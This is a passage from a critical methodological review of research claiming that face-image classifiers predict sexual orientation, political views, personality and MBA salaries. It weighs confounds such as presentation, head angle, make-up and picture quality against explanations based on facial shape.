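Leuner also shrank the photographs to a single pixel, which contains only the average colour. With one picture per person, the classifier was then barely better than chance, so the useful information must lie mostly in how the colours are arranged. A beard darkens the lower squares, a cap darkens the upper ones, and long hair or a bright wall changes the edges. Face width could also have a small effect, because a wider face puts more skin in the outer squares. Reducing a photograph to squares therefore doesn't remove facial shape as completely as Leuner says.

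Leuner's average faces were brighter for gay men than for straight men, and brighter for straight women than for lesbians. Wang and Kosinski's average faces showed the same pattern. Leuner lists make-up, the use of phone cameras rather than professional studios, photo editing and a biological difference as possible causes.

The blurred pictures show that crude colour information can predict the label, but the embedding classifier may not have used it. For men, with one picture each, the embeddings scored only 0.05 higher than the blurred pictures. Leuner could have checked whether the embedding already contained the colour information by combining it with the 75 colour values. If the combination predicted the label no better than the embedding alone, the embedding would probably already contain most of the useful colour information.

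### Beards, glasses and head angle

Leuner next tried to remove particular cues. In his collection, 57% of straight men and 44% of gay men had facial hair, a difference that alone would give an AUC of about 0.57. He chose 1,969 pictures for each combination of orientation and facial hair, so that facial hair no longer predicted orientation, and retrained the embedding classifier. Its AUC was about 0.67, almost the same as before.

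The presence of facial hair can't explain much of the result for men. However, Leuner counted short stubble and a full beard as the same thing, so gay and straight men could still differ in facial hair style.

Leuner also balanced the men's pictures for glasses and again got about 0.67. This result is not very informative, because 20% of both gay and straight men wore glasses, so the control had almost nothing to remove. Among women, 20% of lesbians and 4% of straight women wore glasses. That difference alone gives an AUC of 0.58, but Leuner could not balance the women's pictures because too few straight women wore glasses. He did not control for make-up.

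To examine camera angle, he used the head angles that Face++ estimated for each photograph. The table also gives a rough AUC for each angle alone, calculated from his correlations assuming normal distributions and groups of equal size.

| Head movement | Correlation with orientation, women | Correlation, men | Estimated AUC, women | Estimated AUC, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up or down | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
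| Tilted sideways | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Turned to one side | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Straight women's pictures were taken from above somewhat more often than lesbians', and gay men's slightly more often than straight men's. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues predicted the direction of both differences, but the differences are too small to explain the landmark scores by themselves. The difference in sideways tilt between gay and straight men is larger. Sideways tilt doesn't change the distances between landmarks, but it could affect the embeddings, since Leuner describes cropping and shrinking the pictures without rotating them.

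This is evidence against camera angle as the main cause in Leuner's collection, but it is weaker evidence about Wang and Kosinski's pictures, which came from different people. Leuner had already excluded pictures with the head more than 10 degrees up or down or more than 15 degrees to one side. Face++ estimated each angle from a single photograph, so its errors could hide part of the relationship. Leuner also tested each angle separately, and a combination might predict more.

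Leuner's last control used six photographs in which Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell had each posed twice, once to look stereotypically straight and once to look stereotypically gay. Between poses, they changed their glasses, facial hair or make-up, and turned their heads to an angle that differed by more than 11 degrees. All three classifiers gave each person the same label in both photographs. Leuner calculated that this would happen by chance once in 512 times.

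That calculation assumes every label was an independent coin toss. A classifier that labeled everybody straight would also be perfectly consistent. A score could also fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the label.

Another reason for caution is that the blurred-picture classifier was as consistent as the others, although its input was only 25 coloured squares. Recognising a person's features can't explain that consistency. Leuner suggests that the similar lighting, backgrounds and clothing in each pair may have helped. The test included only three people, so it can't show that the classifiers are unaffected by presentation.

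### Different features in the two studies

The facial contour was at least as informative as any other feature in Wang and Kosinski's study, but among the least informative in Leuner's. In Leuner's study, the best features were the eyes for women and the eyes and eyebrows for men, and the nose had no predictive value for men. Leuner's classifiers also did better on women than on men, the reverse of Wang and Kosinski's result.

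If hormones before birth had a strong and general effect on the jaw, the contour should have been useful in both collections. The reversal counts against that explanation, though not decisively. Leuner's subjects were younger and included many Asian people. His straight women also included an unknown number of transgender women, which he thinks may have made the women's groups easier to separate. The real facial differences between groups could therefore have varied from one collection to the other.

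Differences in presentation between gay and straight people could vary from one photo collection to another for similar reasons. Fashions in beards, make-up and selfies depend on age, country and website. Leuner's average face for gay men had a clearer smile than his average face for straight men, and smiling changes the shape of the mouth and eyes. Nobody has measured how much of his landmark score came from smiling.

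The two studies together make it very likely that dating photographs contain information about sexual orientation. They don't establish how much of that information comes from face shape, because neither study compared people photographed under the same conditions with the same expression.

### Later checks

*Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (Gelman, 2024) presents a reanalysis, sent in by an anonymous psychologist, of the data that Wang and Kosinski had shared online. Wang and Kosinski wrote that they had removed some users at random to balance the groups. The reanalysis repeated this step five million times, shuffling the data each time. Every run left at least 3,994 gay men and 3,760 lesbians, more than the 3,947 and 3,441 that Wang and Kosinski reported.

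The reanalysis also retrained the classifiers on a later version of the data after one shuffle. Every AUC was below 0.57, far lower than the published 0.81 and 0.71. Wang and Kosinski had warned that they had added a little random noise to protect people's privacy, but they expected only minimal differences. Gelman thinks the discrepancy is larger than that, but he had not checked the data or run the code himself.

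A mistake in the reanalysis could also produce such low scores. For example, if the code matched people to their embeddings by row number, shuffling only one of the two lists would pair people with the wrong embeddings. Running the original code on the unshuffled data and then checking every match after the shuffle would settle this. Leuner's independent photographs make it unlikely that there was no signal, but they can't confirm the 0.81.

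Kosinski and Wang list a second successful replication by another team, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022). Its title attributes the signal to presentation, which supports their privacy warning more than their explanation based on facial shape.

Calling Bullshit recommends measuring faces directly in three dimensions, which would remove the effects of camera distance and angle. Researchers could scan gay and straight volunteers with neutral expressions and no make-up, glasses or beards, and collect the same people's dating-site pictures. They would train one classifier on the scans and another on the dating pictures. If both did equally well on new volunteers, facial shape could account for the signal. If only the classifier trained on dating pictures worked, presentation or the way the pictures were made would be the better explanation.

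## Classifiers of political orientation and personality

None of the studies of dating photographs controlled how people posed or how the camera was set up. Research on political orientation has used tighter controls, moving from profile pictures to laboratory portraits of volunteers without make-up, jewellery or beards. Predictions from the laboratory portraits were less accurate, but still better than chance.

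### A million profile pictures

*Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) is based on one profile picture from each of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. About 108,000 were Facebook users and the rest used a dating website. They reported their own political views. From the dating website, Kosinski kept only the users who called themselves liberal or conservative, about half of the total, which makes the task easier than ranking everyone.

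He cropped the pictures tightly around the face and used a recognition network, VGGFace2, to turn each into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. A logistic regression then predicted whether the person was liberal or conservative. The AUC was between 0.70 and 0.72 for dating-site users in the three countries and 0.73 for Facebook users. A regression trained on American dating-site users scored 0.71 on the Facebook pictures, so it can't have relied mainly on something specific to the dating site.

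In the United States, men, older people and white people are more likely to be conservative, and all three characteristics are visible in a face. Kosinski therefore recalculated the AUC using only pairs of people of the same gender, ethnicity and age (to within a year). The AUC fell by about 0.035 on average, to between 0.65 and 0.71.

He also tested how well head angle, expression, glasses, facial hair and a personality questionnaire predicted politics without the embedding. These are the results for Facebook users.

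| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Face embedding | 0.73 |
| Face embedding, matched pairs only | 0.71 |
| Answers to a 100-item personality questionnaire | 0.66 |
| Head angle, expression, glasses and facial hair combined | 0.59 |
| Head angle | 0.58 |
| Expression | 0.57 |
| Glasses or facial hair | 0.51–0.52 |

Liberals tended to face the camera more directly and looked surprised more often and disgusted less often. If these measured cues were independent of everything else the classifier used, removing them would lower its AUC only from 0.73 to about 0.72.

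That doesn't rule out presentation as the main explanation, because the list of cues leaves out make-up, lighting and camera distance. It includes sadness, disgust, anger, surprise and fear, but not happiness, which is common in profile pictures. As in Leuner's study, errors in the software's estimates could also make the cues seem weaker than they are. Kosinski accepts that more such cues, measured better, might account for the whole result.

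### Shirt collars in Danish campaign portraits

In *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023) looked for the cues that such a classifier uses. They used portraits of candidates in Denmark's 2017 local elections and labelled each candidate left-wing or right-wing by party. They excluded 118 candidates who did not appear to be of European origin, because these candidates stood for left-wing parties much more often. This left about 3,300 candidates.

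In Denmark, red stands for the left and blue for the right, so the colour of a tie or background could reveal a person's party. The researchers converted the pictures to greyscale, cropped them to the face and aligned them. They then retrained an existing image network separately for men and women, using 70% of the pictures for training and 15% for the final test.

Heat maps showed that the network was using something outside the face for men, apparently their shirt collars. The researchers cropped the men's pictures again to leave only the face and retrained the network. Its accuracy for men fell from 65% to 61%, the same as for women. Guessing would give 50%. The test set had only about 500 people, men and women combined, so some of the four-point drop could be chance. Even so, a crop that looks like a picture of a face can still include clothing that helps a classifier.

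The researchers also tested the networks on members of the Danish parliament. Accuracy was 61% for women and 57% for men.

Next, they compared the networks' scores with features that other software had measured in the faces. A positive correlation in this table means that the network rated people with more of the feature as more right-wing.

| Feature | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Happy expression | 0.17 | 0.15 |
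| Attractiveness | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Width of the face relative to its height | 0.02 | – |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with the other. Happy expressions therefore account for about 3% of the variation in the men's scores, and most of what the networks used remains unexplained.

The attractiveness scores are also hard to interpret as a measure of face shape. They came from a network trained on people's ratings of other photographs, and make-up or flattering light can raise such ratings. Candidates choose portraits to win votes, and Rasmussen and colleagues point out that politicians on the left and right may have different reasons to smile.

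### Portraits taken in a laboratory

Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, removed many of these cues before taking the picture. They photographed volunteers at an American private university in 2018 and 2019 and analysed 591 of them, aged 22 on average. The procedure was strict:

1. Each volunteer put on a black T-shirt, took off all jewellery and shaved off any facial hair.
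2. The volunteer wiped off make-up until a fresh wipe came away clean, and pulled back their hair with a headband and pins.
3. They sat upright in front of a neutral background. The same model of camera and lens stood 137 centimetres from the back of the chair, level with their eyes.
4. The photographer checked that both ears looked the same size and that the chin pointed straight at the camera.
5. The volunteer breathed in, relaxed the face while breathing out, and looked at the camera with a closed mouth.

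A research assistant who did not know the study's purpose chose the best picture of each volunteer and cropped it from the hairline to the chin.

The volunteers had answered five questions about their votes and their social and economic views. The researchers combined the answers into one score and removed the part that age, gender and ethnicity could predict. They then predicted the rest from VGGFace2 embeddings, each time training the formula on 590 people and testing it on the remaining one.

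The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.30. The face therefore accounted for about 4.8% of the variation in political orientation. The typical prediction error was only about 2% smaller than if the researchers had predicted the average score for everyone.

For comparison with the profile pictures, a correlation of 0.22 is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.62 if half the people are liberal and half conservative. The prediction would correctly order two people picked at random from the whole political range about 57% of the time.

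The classifier trained on Kosinski's profile pictures reached an AUC of 0.72, equivalent to a correlation of 0.38. Presentation may not account for the whole difference between 0.38 and 0.22, because this classifier also had more than a thousand times as many training examples. Training it on 590 randomly chosen profile pictures would show how much of the difference comes from the size of the training set.

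### Human raters

Kosinski and colleagues also asked online workers to judge the volunteers' politics from the same portraits, and reported a correlation of 0.21, almost the same as the algorithm's. This figure needs more caution because it is for the average of 11 raters, and only 145 of the faces had that many ratings.

| Raters per face | Faces | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 591 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 549 | 0.05 |
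| 8 | 375 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 145 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 94 | 0.16 |
| 13 | 59 | 0.02 |

One person judging one face did no better than guessing, with a correlation of 0.02. Averaging 11 equally good and independent raters can multiply that correlation by at most √11, or about 3.3, which would raise it to about 0.07. The rest of the rise to 0.21 probably comes from chance and from the smaller set of faces. The 0.21 is also the highest of the 15 figures the researchers calculated, so the human results add little support to the algorithm's.

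### Explanations that survive the controls

The laboratory procedure makes clothing, jewellery, make-up, beards, selfie angles and differences between cameras unlikely explanations. The distance from face to camera could still vary slightly, because the researchers measured from the chair and some people's faces were closer to the lens than others. The effect would be tiny. For the man on the building site, moving his face from 110 to 105 centimetres away would reduce his cheekbone ratio by about 0.25%.

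Kosinski and colleagues checked several other possibilities using the 436 volunteers whom three assistants had all labelled "Caucasian":

- Skin and eye colour: the brightness and colour of the cheeks and pupils did not predict politics (a correlation of 0.02). This also makes a difference in lighting an unlikely cause.
- Expression: software estimates of six emotions did not predict politics either (0.00).
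- Background and hair: covering these areas hardly changed the predictions. The most influential areas included the eyes, eyebrows, bridge of the nose, corners of the mouth and the groove above the upper lip.

Body weight is harder to rule out. The researchers calculated body mass index for the 274 people who reported their height and weight. Its correlation with liberal views was −0.12 after controlling for age and gender, which is not statistically significant in a group of that size. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to −0.24. Adding body mass index to the face-based predictions did not improve them, but that would also happen if the embeddings already contained information about weight.

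Some effects of grooming, such as plucked eyebrows, remain after someone washes off make-up, as do the effects of skin care, sun and smoking. A person who often frowns may also have faint lines or a tense mouth in a portrait that software classifies as neutral.

The researchers include some of these effects in what they call stable facial features. They suggest that people's faces might affect how others treat them and so influence their politics, that genes or upbringing might affect both face and politics, or that habits such as diet and smiling might gradually change the face. "Stable" features are therefore ones that are hard to change on the day of the photograph, and they need not be inborn.

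Ancestry is another possible explanation. The label "Caucasian" covers people whose families came from many places, and these groups may differ in both average face shape and politics. Genetic data or detailed family histories would allow a finer comparison than a yes-or-no label.

### The size of the lower face

To find a difference that people could interpret, Kosinski and colleagues turned to landmarks. They divided the height of the lower face by the distance between the pupils:

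lower face size = lower facial height / pupil distance

Conservatives had slightly larger lower faces. The ratio of lower-face length to the distance between the pupils had a correlation of −0.14 with liberal views, after removing the effects of age and gender. The ratio averaged 1.02, with a standard deviation of 0.09. For someone whose pupils are 63 millimetres apart, being one standard deviation more conservative therefore goes with a lower face about 0.8 millimetres longer (0.14 × 0.09 × 63).

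Such a small difference can't be seen in any one person, and it could come partly from people holding their chins slightly differently or from software placing chin points slightly lower on heavier faces. Lower face size and body mass index had a correlation of 0.28, so the two are difficult to separate. Three-dimensional scans, which the researchers also recommend, would help with head angle but not with weight.

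The ratio of face width to height, a popular measure of masculinity in earlier research, did not predict politics.

### From students to politicians

The researchers also applied the formula from the laboratory portraits to official photographs of 3,401 American, British and Canadian politicians. The correlation with party was 0.13 overall (an AUC of about 0.57), 0.15 in the United States and Canada, and 0.08 in the United Kingdom. It was positive for men and women, and for smiling and unsmiling faces.

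This is useful evidence because the formula came from portraits without smiles, collars or campaign lighting, so it could not have learned, for example, that conservatives prefer a certain kind of portrait. The result also makes it unlikely that the formula only picked up day-to-day changes in the laboratory's lighting, since those would not help predict politicians' orientation.

The signal was very weak, however, accounting for less than 2% of the variation. The researchers also mention evidence that right-wing voters prefer candidates who look conservative, so politicians' faces could differ by orientation even if ordinary voters' faces did not. Testing the formula on new volunteers photographed by another laboratory would avoid this problem.

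### Personality from self-taken pictures

Researchers usually describe personality using five traits, known as the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People rate themselves on a questionnaire, so a classifier trained on the answers learns to predict how people describe themselves.

For *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (2020), Kachur, Osin and colleagues recruited Russian-speaking volunteers through social networks. The volunteers answered 75 questions and uploaded several pictures of themselves in return for a free personality report. The researchers asked for good light, a neutral expression and no make-up. They discarded careless questionnaires and pictures with strong expressions or large head angles, which left 12,447 people and 31,367 pictures.

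A recognition network turned each picture into 128 numbers, and a second network predicted the five traits from them. The researchers tested the method on 1,245 people who were not in the training set. The table shows the correlations between the predictions and these people's questionnaire scores. For comparison, it also gives results that Kachur and colleagues list for a 2017 study by S. Hu and others, which used three-dimensional face scans taken in controlled conditions.

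| Trait | Self-taken pictures, men | Self-taken pictures, women | 3D scans, men | 3D scans, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| Extraversion | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Agreeableness | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Openness | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The average for self-taken pictures was 0.24. For two people picked at random, the network would correctly identify the higher scorer on a trait 58% of the time.

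For women, the scans predicted almost nothing, while the self-taken pictures predicted every trait to some extent. This fits the idea that much of the signal came from how women took their pictures. The difference could also reflect the studies' different methods and the much smaller sample in the study of scans, which included 405 men and 429 women.

The strong result for conscientiousness may reflect picture quality rather than face shape, since conscientious people may follow instructions more carefully, find better light and send a sharper picture. Age could also contribute, because people tend to become more conscientious as they get older. The volunteers were between 18 and 60, and the researchers trained separate networks for men and women but not for different ages.

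Different pictures of one person usually received similar scores, with 79% to 88% of the variation lying between people rather than between pictures of the same person. If someone took all their selfies in the same room with the same phone, the room and phone could also have made their scores similar.

Kachur and colleagues, some of whom worked for the companies AIPictor and BestFitMe, acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of facial features from those of make-up, angle, slight expressions and the other choices people make when they take a picture. They also found that the predicted traits were more closely related to one another than the questionnaire scores were, and suggest that differences in picture quality may be one reason.

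### MBA graduates and their pay

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) applied an updated version of this software to LinkedIn profile pictures. The software's developers had by then expanded their collection to 128,453 people. The study covered 96,909 people who graduated from American MBA programmes between 2000 and 2023 and took a first job in the United States.

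The study used pay estimates from Revelio Labs, a data company, which based them on job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. A link between a face and estimated pay is therefore a link between a picture and the kind of job a person held.

They used a regression to find the combination of the five trait scores that best predicted pay in the first job. They then ranked graduates by this combination and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. The table shows how the difference in pay changed as they added controls.

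| Controls included | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Also race | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| Also attractiveness and characteristics of the picture | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Also age at graduation | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Also business school | 4.3% | 4.7% |

The third row is the most relevant to what the software detects. Controlling for attractiveness and for characteristics of the picture, such as blur, glasses, expression, apparent age and signs of editing, removed more than half of the difference for men. The study did not control directly for clothing, background or camera distance, and doing so might reduce the difference further.

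A difference between the top and bottom fifths can make the underlying relationship sound stronger than it is. If the logarithm of pay has a standard deviation of about 0.5, as the published quartiles suggest, the relationship in the final figures accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in log pay. Of two otherwise similar graduates, the one with the more favourable picture would have the higher estimated pay about 51% of the time.

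The researchers note that the final difference of 4.3% exceeds the 3.5% pay gap between Black and white men, and that one standard deviation in attractiveness is worth only 1.4% for men. The second comparison is uneven because the top and bottom fifths of the personality scores are about 2.8 standard deviations apart. Over the same range, attractiveness would be worth about 3.9%, close to the difference for the personality scores.

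Fitting the combination and measuring the difference on the same people also produces a positive result when the scores are random. In the full sample, five random scores would produce an average difference of about 1% for men and 2% for women, well below the measured 4.3% and 4.7%. In a smaller group from leading business schools, the researchers report differences of 22% for 883 men and about 16% for 217 women. Random scores would produce about 10% and 20% in groups of those sizes, so the women's result is not evidence of a relationship.

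Another problem is that many of the men's profile pictures were probably taken after they started the job. The men were 30 on average when they finished their MBA but looked 34 in the pictures. A bank or consulting firm may pay for professional portraits of its staff, so the software could be detecting the result of a well-paid job instead of a trait that led to it, much as company portraits may have made Wu and Zhang's non-criminals look relaxed.

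The strongest associations were with how long people stayed in their first job. The difference between the top and bottom fifths was 20% for men and 37% for women. Picture habits could contribute too, since someone who never changes jobs has less reason to replace an old profile picture.

### The researchers' checks on the pictures

Guenzel and colleagues had two pictures of each of 273 people, one from LinkedIn and one from a business-school directory, taken eight years earlier on average. People who scored one point higher on a trait in the directory picture scored between 0.57 and 0.69 points higher in the LinkedIn picture. This is good evidence that the software detects something lasting, so the lighting of a single picture is an unlikely explanation for the scores. The lasting signal could still include a habitual smile or a preference for make-up.

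The researchers also report slopes of 0.93 to 0.96 when they force the fitted line through zero. These higher figures mean little, because two unrelated sets of scores with the same average (about 0.5) and spread (about 0.12) would also give a slope of about 0.95.

To test the effect of smiling, researchers ran the software on laboratory pictures of 65 people with neutral and happy faces. The variance of the scores within people was less than a third of the variance between people. That means the standard deviation within people was less than 58% of the standard deviation between them, so a smile could still change a person's score considerably. The test also doesn't establish whether smiling shifts scores in a consistent direction, which would matter if people in some jobs smile more.

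Predicting the first job from the directory pictures alone would answer the objection about timing, because students had those pictures taken before they graduated. Photographing graduates the way Kosinski and colleagues photographed their volunteers would test the role of presentation.

### Reactions to the labour-market study

Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* compared the study to phrenology, the discredited practice of judging character from the shape of the skull. It also said investigations had found commercial personality software extremely unreliable. Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim* reports that critics have described about two dozen papers, including Kachur and colleagues', as "ML-laundered", a phrase suggesting that machine learning has given an old idea new respectability. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), on the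 economics blog Marginal Revolution, the writer said he had read the paper and was impressed.

Guenzel and colleagues say they do not advocate using the software to screen applicants, and call such screening statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form". They argue that an employer could adjust the software to treat racial groups equally, but it would still reject some people within each group because of their faces. They add that screening would weaken people's incentive to become more conscientious, since the change might not show in a photograph.

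That argument assumes that the software responds mostly to features people can't easily change. But Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary*, published by the business school where two of the researchers work, lists how people present themselves in photos as one possible link between faces and personality. If presentation is the main link, applicants could improve their scores by hiring a photographer, and the scores would partly measure who can afford one.

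A later version, *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2026), adds that people tend to enter occupations that value their predicted traits and earn more when their occupation matches those traits. This pattern would be expected if the scores measured personality, but it could also arise if each occupation had its own style of portrait, for example if salespeople smiled more than engineers. Scoring people from pictures taken before they chose an occupation would distinguish these explanations.
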